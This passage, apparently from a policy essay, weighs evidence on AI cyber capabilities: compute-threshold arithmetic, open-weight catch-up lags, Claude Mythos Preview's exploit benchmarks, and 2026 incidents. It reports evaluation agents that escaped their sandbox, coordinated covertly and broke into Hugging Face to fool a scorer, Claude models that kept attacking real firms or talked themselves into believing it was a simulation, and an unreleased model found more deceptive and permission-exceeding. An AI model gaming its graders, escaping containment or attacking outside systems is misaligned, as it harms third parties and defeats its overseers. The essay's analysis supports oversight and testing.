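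The best model on that leaderboard averaged only 52%, so the figure shows how quickly smaller models reach middling ability but is weak evidence about the frontier. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. A model with a tenth of the parameters isn't necessarily cheaper to train, because its developer may have used ten times as much text. It is much cheaper to run, though, which matters more for misuse.

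Puri then estimated the computing that someone would need for four campaigns, each based on real cases:

- phishing emails to about 1,000 employees of one company, as in a 2015 fraud that cost Ubiquiti Networks over $46 million;
- about 100,000 fake nude images of real people, which criminals use for sexual extortion;
- phone calls in which a cloned voice asks the victim's friends or relatives for money;
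- some 65,000 divisive posts over two weeks, as many as a network of bots published around the Brexit referendum.

A single Apple M2 Ultra chip could supply the computing these fake-content campaigns need, across most of the estimated range. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would exceed the highest estimate. Lowering compute limits would hardly help, because limits low enough to catch the campaigns would also catch ordinary research. One ordinary biomedical experiment, predicting the structures of 559 proteins, takes as much computing as generating hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

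The simulation covers only the computing, not whether the emails would fool anyone. Puri says nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but he cites a study in which models with just 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

None of the four campaigns is catastrophic in the sense that matters for the argument from novelty, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential services. They can still be terrible for the victims, and a society could reasonably decide that widespread fraud and extortion deserve more attention than remote disasters. But these dangers are already known, since the phishing fraud and the Brexit bots both predate modern language models. Puri also mentions that designing a deadly pathogen might take very little computing, but he didn't simulate that. His results are therefore a good reason to act against known misuse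 of small models, but only weak evidence that these models have catastrophic abilities nobody has seen.

### Why the biggest spenders still get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it can make sense to watch large models more closely even when small ones improve quickly. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute and f depends on the price of chips and the efficiency of algorithms. As f improves, a given performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

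Suppose the leader spends $100 million on a model and a rival spends $10 million, and efficiency triples every year. After about 25 months, the rival can train a model as good as the leader's old one. But by then the leader's $100 million buys what would have cost $1 billion at the start, so the leader is still the first to reach new capabilities. In practice the gap can widen, because the leading companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret.

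This is a conceptual model, not a measurement, and it assumes that performance follows spending and that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements. Zhang and colleagues' results in competition mathematics show that better training methods can beat old records at a given level of compute, and a small company could find such a method first. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a leader can erase its own advantage by releasing its model's parameters.

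Pilz and colleagues add that a lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Similarly, if a model only needs to reach a certain level to help someone make a weapon, every developer that reaches that level creates the danger, however far ahead the leader is by then. The lead is mainly useful as a warning, and they want governments to require the biggest investors to report dangerous capabilities. They also hope that leaders will use their stronger models for defence, for example by fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attacking may be much easier than defending.

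### When a tenth of the compute is enough

The same reasoning shows how quickly a fixed compute threshold can become outdated. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model with 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and that the compute needed for it then falls by a factor of g each year. The time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough is

months = 12 × log 10 / log g

A tenfold fall in the compute needed takes about 25 months if g is 3, 15 months if g is 6, and 10 months if g is 16. After that, a developer could train a new model with the same capability and stay well under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Another tenfold fall takes just as long. With distillation, a developer might cut the compute tenfold as soon as it can collect enough answers from the first model.

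The three values of g are assumptions that run from fairly slow to very fast progress. Measured rates differ widely, mostly because researchers measure different things. Pilz and colleagues collected several early ones, and Puri's fall in model size gives another:

| Quantity | Reported change | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for an image classifier, 2012–2022 | Halves every 9 months | 30 months |
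| Compute for a language model, preliminary estimate | Halves every 10 to 25 months | 33 to 83 months |
| Price of matching GPT-3, a company's claim | Falls to a tenth in two years | 24 months |
| Price of training an image classifier, 2017–2021 | Falls from over $1,000 to $5 | About 21 months |
| Size of a language model with a 35% average | Falls tenfold in a year | 12 months |

The first two rows measure only improvements in algorithms, while the prices also reflect cheaper chips. The last row gives the number of parameters, which is only one part of training compute. Even the slowest of the three assumed rates is faster than the early estimates for algorithms alone, but those estimates end around 2023 and leave out much of what developers now do after pretraining. None of the figures is for a dangerous ability, and the resources needed for one could fall much faster or more slowly than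 those needed for general performance.

### Measured catch-up lags

Another approach is to measure the time between the release of a closed frontier model and the release of an open-weight model that does equally well. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with photos of furniture assembly.

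The figures most relevant to danger come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the general lag at four to eight months. The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have always been closed.

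Later results suggest that the lag may be longer for the hardest tasks. AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and it did not refuse to help with attacks. The site suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. One guess is that a model may learn little about attacks from a teacher model that won't demonstrate them.

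Public tests may also make the lag look too short, because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. That would fit the wider gap on Artificial Analysis's index after the switch to private tests.

These lags also don't measure how long small models take to catch up. Even if efficiency improved sixteenfold a year, the compute needed to match a given model would fall by a factor of only about 2.5 in four months. A company that trails by four months is therefore either spending almost as much as the leaders or borrowing heavily from their work. A model that runs on a laptop should take longer to catch up.

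A lag of four to seven months gives useful warning if people act on it. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, but in most cases it's much too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. AISI warns that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, The Decoder reported. Evaluators who see a frontier model before its release get extra time, because Epoch AI and AISI count the lag from release dates.

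### Do small models gain more from elicitation?

Suppose elicitation is worth a tenfold increase in training compute for every model. A small model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP then performs like one trained with 10²⁵, and a frontier model trained with 10²⁶ performs like one trained with 10²⁷. The frontier model is still ahead by a factor of 100. Elicitation narrows the gap only if it helps small models more than large ones. Comparing a small model with elicitation to a large model without it can't show whether that is the case.

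The older evidence favours large models. Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements work only once a model is big enough, and that step-by-step reasoning typically helps bigger models more. Goemans and colleagues think the effect of model size depends on the enhancement. Simple tools add less as models become more broadly competent, but complicated systems, in which a model takes many steps with many tools, can add more when the base model is strong. They cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. They also concede that many of the best-known demonstrations used frontier or near-frontier models, so the base model still limits what enhancements can achieve. They reply that cheap gains let more people do dangerous things even if frontier models stay ahead.

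Recursive self-aggregation also helped stronger models. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%, a gain of about 21 points. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on one mathematics test and 29 on the other. The tests are too different for a proper comparison, but these results don't suggest that the method mainly helps small models or mainly large ones.

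Small models may still surprise us more, because companies work hard to elicit a flagship model's abilities before release, while hardly anyone does the same for most of the thousands of small models. Even if a small model has less to gain in total, more of that gain may remain undiscovered. This is probably the best version of the equal-uncertainty objection. Researchers could test it by applying the same elicitation, with the same budget, to models of several sizes on the same dangerous-capability evaluations.

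In the meantime, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level evaluators consider dangerous. If later enhancements typically improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, the buffer should be about that wide. Most small models would fall well below it, but some models just behind the frontier would not.

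## Claude Mythos Preview compared with smaller models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at attacking software that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Within days, security companies were trying to get the same results from older and cheaper models.

Much of the resulting dispute comes from treating finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as the same skill. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but unable to build exploits.

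### What Anthropic reported

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when they told it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

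The researchers put the model on an isolated machine with a program's source code, asked it in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it work. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

The biggest change was in developing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos succeeded 181 times, with five attempts at each of 50 flaws, which raised the success rate from under 1% to 72%. Anthropic designed and ran the test, which started every attempt from a crash that someone had already found and left out some of Firefox's normal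 defences, so the 72% is not the chance of breaking into an ordinary user's browser.

Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's other claims. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed at the time of the announcement, so the company withheld the details. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them. But Anthropic sends the most severe findings to reviewers first, so those 198 may not be typical of the thousands that remain.

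### Was Anthropic surprised?

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos to have these abilities, and that these came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Neither statement is a forecast. The second describes an existing model, and the first leaves open whether Anthropic expected the result, since anyone who trains a model to repair code better might expect it to attack code better too. Anthropic's tests are better evidence of surprise, because a company that expected such a large improvement would probably have prepared harder ones. Mythos came close to the maximum score on most of them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that no public exploit benchmark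 was hard enough to measure the model when it came out.

Outsiders who followed the trend would have been wrong mainly about the date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after accounting for the model's larger size and the time that had passed. He still thinks it crossed a threshold beyond which its hacking skills became "quite scary". Even steady progress will eventually cross a danger threshold, and defenders who rely on a forecast that is seven months late will be unprepared when it does.

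### Why Anthropic held the model back

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. The Mythos safety report says the model's hacking abilities were the main reason for not releasing it to the public.

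Critics suspected that Anthropic withheld the model for commercial reasons. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Anthropic may well have had both safety and commercial reasons. Its motive doesn't change the model's test scores, but withholding the model is weaker evidence of danger if a shortage of computing capacity also played a part.

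### The simulated attack

The UK's AISI tested Mythos itself. Its hardest exercise with a clear result was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

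Mythos's three finishes alone are weak evidence that it is better than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos's about one time in ten. Mythos's higher average makes luck a less likely explanation. The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

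Mythos at first failed a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that the model had two versions, an early one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. AISI later reported that the April version completed the industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. Some of the doubts about Mythos came from tests of the early version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

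### Giving other models the same flaws

The best-known challenge comes from AISLE, a security company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and so benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, took two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, one in the FreeBSD operating system and the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. He cut out the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained each flaw and asked eight cheap models whether it was vulnerable. The models got some background but no tools, and the OpenBSD prompt also told them which behaviour to consider.

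Vidoc Security, which sells a similar product, gave the models it tested more freedom in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 worked as agents in a public coding tool. The company chose the file, the model divided it into sections, and a separate copy of the model inspected each section. Vidoc ran the test three times for each flaw. Neither model is small, so the test shows how far Mythos was ahead of the previous frontier models but provides little evidence about small ones.

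Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models whole files with a simple request to find the vulnerability, as Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes. Fort then went further than any of these tests in *System Over Model*, for which he built a simple program that sends every part of an operating system's core to a cheap model. The results for the two flaws were:

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
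|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, with hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 |
| Vidoc Security | One file, inspected in sections | Found by both models in every run | Found by Opus 4.6 in every run, by GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep | One whole file | Found by none of 5 models | Found by none of 5 models |
| Fort, second test | The whole core of the system | Found | No claim of success |

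The Semgrep results and the last entry come from *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems. The reviewer adds that Semgrep's models mostly failed even when the researchers pointed them to the right function.

Opus 4.6 found both flaws every time in Vidoc's test and neither in Semgrep's. Someone who had seen only Semgrep's test would have badly underestimated this older model, as the equal-uncertainty objection predicts. But the people who designed these tests knew which file or function contained a flaw. An attacker starts with thousands of files and doesn't know whether any of them contains one. Fort's second test is the only one in the table that removes this advantage, and the only flaw found in it was the FreeBSD one, which Anthropic had called relatively straightforward.

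### Nine flaws and a sceptic

In *Will It Mythos?*, swelljoe (2026), a programmer with no security product to promote, tested models on nine flaws that Mythos had found. He restored each program to its state before the fix and told each model which file to examine, but not what was wrong with it. The models could read the rest of the program, and each had one run per flaw.

GPT-5.5 and MiMo, a cheaper Chinese model, had the best complete results, each finding 4 of the 9 flaws. Gemma 4, a much smaller open-weight model from Google, also found four, but crashes had given it extra attempts. swelljoe initially suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated, but ended up surprised by how hard the flaws were to find.

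With nine flaws and one run each, a score of 4 is consistent with a true success rate of about 14% to 79%, so the ranking of the models means little. The choice of flaws also favours Mythos. It scores 9 out of 9 by definition, because the set contains only flaws it found, and nobody counted the flaws it missed or how many attempts it needed. A fairer test would include flaws that people or other models discovered first. However, the set excluded any flaw that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 could not understand when pointed straight at it, which favours the other models.

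### A flaw type where Mythos did badly

Semgrep has a test of this fairer kind for one type of flaw, a missing check that lets one user of a website read another user's data. Human reviewers labelled the examples, so the correct answers don't depend on what any model found.

In June Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 39% at finding flaws, while Anthropic's Claude Code agent scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer models. The score combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model finds). Despite the title, Semgrep hadn't tested Mythos. GLM-5.2 is also not a small model. It has about 750 billion parameters, though it uses only about 40 billion for each token.

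In August, Semgrep tested a version of Mythos itself on programs containing 144 flaws. According to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Mythos found only 20 of them, though 80% of the flaws it reported were real. Its recall ranked 15th of 17. GLM-5.2 found about 23 flaws and Claude Opus 5 about 55.

This is good evidence that Mythos isn't better at everything in cybersecurity, but it can't support an exact ranking. Mythos ran only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it by a different method. Changing the software around one OpenAI model changed the share of flaws it found by a factor of 6.5. GLM-5.2's combined score was 39% in June and about 27% in August. Semgrep's pipeline, which guides a model to the relevant parts of the code, had the top scores in June, 53% and 61%.

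Other test results are just as uneven. Qwen3 32B, one of the eight models in Fort's first test, correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but wrongly rated the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort calls this a "jagged" frontier. If he is right, it is riskier to exempt a model merely because a generally stronger one has passed its tests.

### The cost of false alarms

A model that flags every function as vulnerable will never miss a flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model finds all ten. Its users will have to sort through about 100 false alarms if it also flags 1% of the sound functions, and about 5,000 if it flags half of them.

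After a reader raised this problem, Fort showed seven of the models the FreeBSD function with the flaw fixed. They still reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 answers. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right all three times, but a model that raised a false alarm half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of doing the same. Fixed code that closely resembles faulty code is unusually hard to judge, so these models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary functions.

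Fort replies that other software can filter out the errors, and that a thousand adequate searchers will find more than one brilliant searcher who has to guess where to look. That is plausible for a company with a good filter, but it helps less if a volunteer maintains the program and has to read every report. Relying on a filter also means that the ability belongs to the whole system, which someone has to build, and not to the cheap model alone.

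Mythos raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build exploits, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. But it still makes mistakes. It reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the maintainers accepted only one of them, and it was of low severity.

### Who could build the attack

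AISLE and Vidoc tested whether models could find and explain flaws. Fort also asked his models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got sensible answers, but nobody built or ran an attack. He accepts that building or running one may depend more on having a frontier model.

Two academic benchmarks allow a direct comparison of Mythos with other models. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Cheng and colleagues report that when all models worked in the same set-up, Mythos gained full control of the program with 21 of the flaws and no other model did so with any, though one succeeded with two when it used a private company's tools. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Mythos exploited 157 of them as intended within two hours each, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Only Mythos and one other model could frequently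 exploit flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, though the academics who built ExploitBench checked the results on theirs. The difference between Mythos and Opus 4.6 is far too large to be luck, and it is consistent with the Firefox experiment. In both benchmarks the models started with a description of the flaw or its fix, so the scores measure skill at turning a known flaw into an attack. That skill is dangerous in itself, because attackers can study a published fix and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet.

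### Weighing the evidence

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is much less certain. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos mainly raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

The best evidence for a larger advantage is the number of fixes. Across 21 major organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In Firefox, 271 of the 423 security fixes made in April came from Mythos, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. But Project Glasswing paid for a huge amount of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The results from curl are evidence against a larger advantage, though other AI tools had already searched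 its code thoroughly and may have left little to find.

Epoch AI's judgement seems right, because it explains why Opus 4.6 could find several of Anthropic's showcase flaws in Vidoc's test but rarely managed a full exploit on the two benchmarks. The remaining questions would be easier to settle with an experiment that gave Mythos and several cheaper models the same budget to find flaws in the same large programs, chosen because nobody had searched them recently. People would then check every report without knowing which model wrote it.

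### Open-weight models since then

Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Claims that open-weight models had caught up began much sooner, but most were about finding flaws. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models in coding. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, said GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained on.

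Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is more important for this dispute. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company made it in 2026 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and delayed releasing the parameters because of the model's hacking skills. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) adds that Z.ai deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities. Among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher.

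These are the developer's own figures. GLM-5.3 also beat both American models on another test, CyberGym, but Epoch AI considers that test nearly useless for separating the best models because they all score close to the maximum. In Semgrep's August comparison, GLM-5.3 found fewer flaws than the model it came from. Kimi K3 was far behind the American leaders when government evaluators tested it on Chrome. Open-weight models were therefore probably still behind in building exploits in the summer of 2026, though by less than in April.

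### What each side can claim

Mythos supports the argument from novelty well. The most dangerous skill appeared first in the most capable model, apparently without anyone training for it, and testers found it before the public had access. Defenders then had about four months before an open-weight developer judged its own model too risky to release immediately. But people discuss Mythos because the leap was so large. Most new flagship models have brought nothing comparable, so this case can't show how often novelty is dangerous.

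The objection is right about finding flaws. Models already on sale could do much of that work, and estimates of their ability depended heavily on who tested them and how. GLM-5.3 supports the objection even more strongly. It gained its skill without additional pretraining compute, and a rule that covered only unprecedented models would have applied to Mythos in April but not to GLM-5.3 in August, although Z.ai itself was worried about GLM-5.3.

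The order of events is still a reason to start testing at the frontier. Testing every small model's ability to build exploits in April would probably have found almost nothing. By August the same test was well worth running on models just behind the leaders, and evaluators knew to run it because of what they had seen in Mythos.

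## What incidents show about new and older models

Testing gave early warning about Mythos, but in July 2026 it also caused harm. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

An incident can surprise people because the model can do something its developer didn't expect, because it used its abilities in a way nobody asked for, or because the people running it set something up wrongly. The argument from novelty is about capability, so only the first kind of surprise supports it directly.

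### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 flaws, to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards in its products to see how much the models could do. To contain them, it relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access.

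On July 8 the agents began reaching the internet through a flaw in the service that supplied their software. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several server clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and told the public the next day.

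Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most had an impossible task. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 benchmark tasks that no model has ever solved.

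The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to forge the right answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face to get around that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI first described the internal model as "even more capable" than Sol, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The August report calls it "comparable in scale" to Sol, but says its training made it more persistent and better at working with other agents. A fixed compute threshold would probably have covered both models, but a rule limited to models larger than all earlier ones might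 have missed the internal model.

The 95% figure doesn't show how much more dangerous the internal model was, because it also depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI was running. One Sol agent reproduced a central step of the attack and ran its own code on a Hugging Face worker, so the public model could at least repeat some of what the newer one had already done.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack were more capable than OpenAI had planned for when it designed its sandbox, and they found flaws that nobody knew about. Their behaviour was also unexpected, because they chose to attack a real company. One of the investigators wrote about the attack in the Planned Obsolescence essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

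But OpenAI had less reason to be surprised. By May 26 agents in training had already reached the internet through the same software service. On June 27 staff investigated an alert, traced it to an ExploitGym run, and decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed the evaluations on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on, so by July the main failure was arguably one of management.

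The records were so long that the outside investigators had to delegate much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found several errors in its analysis, expect there are others, and can't rule out that it misled them.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

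The basic cause was misconfiguration. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Claude got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the incident revealed no unexpected capability. Many older models could probably have done the same.

The three models involved behaved very differently:

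- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, realised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
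- An internal research model, the newest, broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

If newer models behave better, that counts against the argument from novelty. Anthropic suggests that they do, but rightly warns that the comparison wasn't controlled. Even if age made no difference, the oldest of three models would behave worst and the newest best one time in six.

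### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next planned release suggests the opposite. On September 28 the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its permissions, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, didn't say which ones.

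The surprise was in the model's behaviour, and this is the best example here of testing that worked. OpenAI found the problem before customers had the model, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that by then the company had also resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. But outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was. Forecasting a model's abilities doesn't help much here either, because a slightly more capable model can behave better or worse than the last one depending on how the developer trains it.

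### Harm before release

A duty that begins at release would have come too late for the breaches in July. It would never have applied to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it.

Requiring more tests wouldn't have been enough either, since the harm happened during tests. A test environment with the safeguards off is one of the riskiest places to run a model. OpenAI estimates that running the models with its usual product instructions and software can make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. The rules most likely to have helped are those requiring secure test environments, live monitoring, and prompt reporting of escapes. If OpenAI had been required to tell an outside body about the events of May, someone might have insisted on better isolation before July.

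Accidents also add to the cost of a test, which was $2 million in the toy calculation. If one test in a hundred caused $50 million of damage to outsiders, the expected cost would rise to $2.5 million. This increase hardly affects the case for testing a frontier model, but it would justify spending up to $500,000 per test on isolation that prevented such accidents.

Such duties shouldn't be limited to unprecedented models. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in one breach and Opus 4.7 kept attacking in another, although neither was its company's newest model. A strong open-weight model running on a private computer with its safeguards removed may also resemble the models in these tests more than it resembles ChatGPT.

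### The flaws of October 2026

Between October 16 and 23 five major security problems became public, and people in the industry began to speak of "Black October". Some critics blamed the spread of cheap, capable models. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by a security company, makes it possible to check what attackers did with each:

| Problem | AI's part in finding it | Known use by attackers |
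|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in the web language PHP | Frontier OpenAI models, with human experts | Widespread attempts, few confirmed successes |
| Flaw in Google's Brotli software | Unclear | On the US government's list of exploited flaws, with few public details |
| Four flaws in Plex Media Server | Unclear | Confirmed, including secret cryptocurrency mining |
| Flaw of the highest severity in GitLab | Unclear | None reported |
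| Weak keys at the certificate company eMudhra | Unclear | None confirmed |

The best-documented incident is PHP2Shell, which involved two flaws in PHP, the language used by around 70% of websites. The PHP project fixed both on October 21 and rated each 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the security firm Calif found the flaws with frontier OpenAI models, and that Google's Wiz used in-house models.

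WIRED's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, adds that Calif found the flaws first and had working attacks by early August. OpenAI and Wiz later found the flaws independently. Researchers had identified some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. The ability to exploit them looks like a real surprise, and it fits the evidence from Mythos that the newest models stand out mainly in turning flaws into attacks.

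However, none of these accounts names the version that Calif used. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most advanced public model on September 1, according to the Reuters reporter Seetharaman, but Calif was in an OpenAI programme and may have had access to a stronger one. Human experts also did part of the work. The case therefore shows what frontier models can add, but not whether an older model would have been enough.

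Even less is known about the attackers. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws on October 17, four days before they became public, and Cloudflare, which protects websites, later counted millions of attempts. The security firm Dream Research found that one group had taken over 24 firewalls in four countries. The firm saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the group's computers but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack.

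Hacktron compared models more directly by asking them to adapt the PHP attack to a new target. Frontier models succeeded within hours, while the open models it tested failed. The company expects the gap to narrow.

A list of new flaws is also a poor measure of harm. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a newly disclosed flaw may not have been used in an attack, and that successful attacks don't necessarily rise as fast as reported flaws. Reports may be rising partly because defenders are searching harder.

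### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considers about as capable. He saw little public sign of change more than a month after its developer released the weights.

After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by it but says he is nervous about it and isn't a cybersecurity expert. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who predicted instability but not disaster. He still believes open models provide balance and people will muddle through.

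The breach at Hugging Face gives his view some support. When the company tried to investigate, the guardrails on closed models didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company therefore ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 events, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts.

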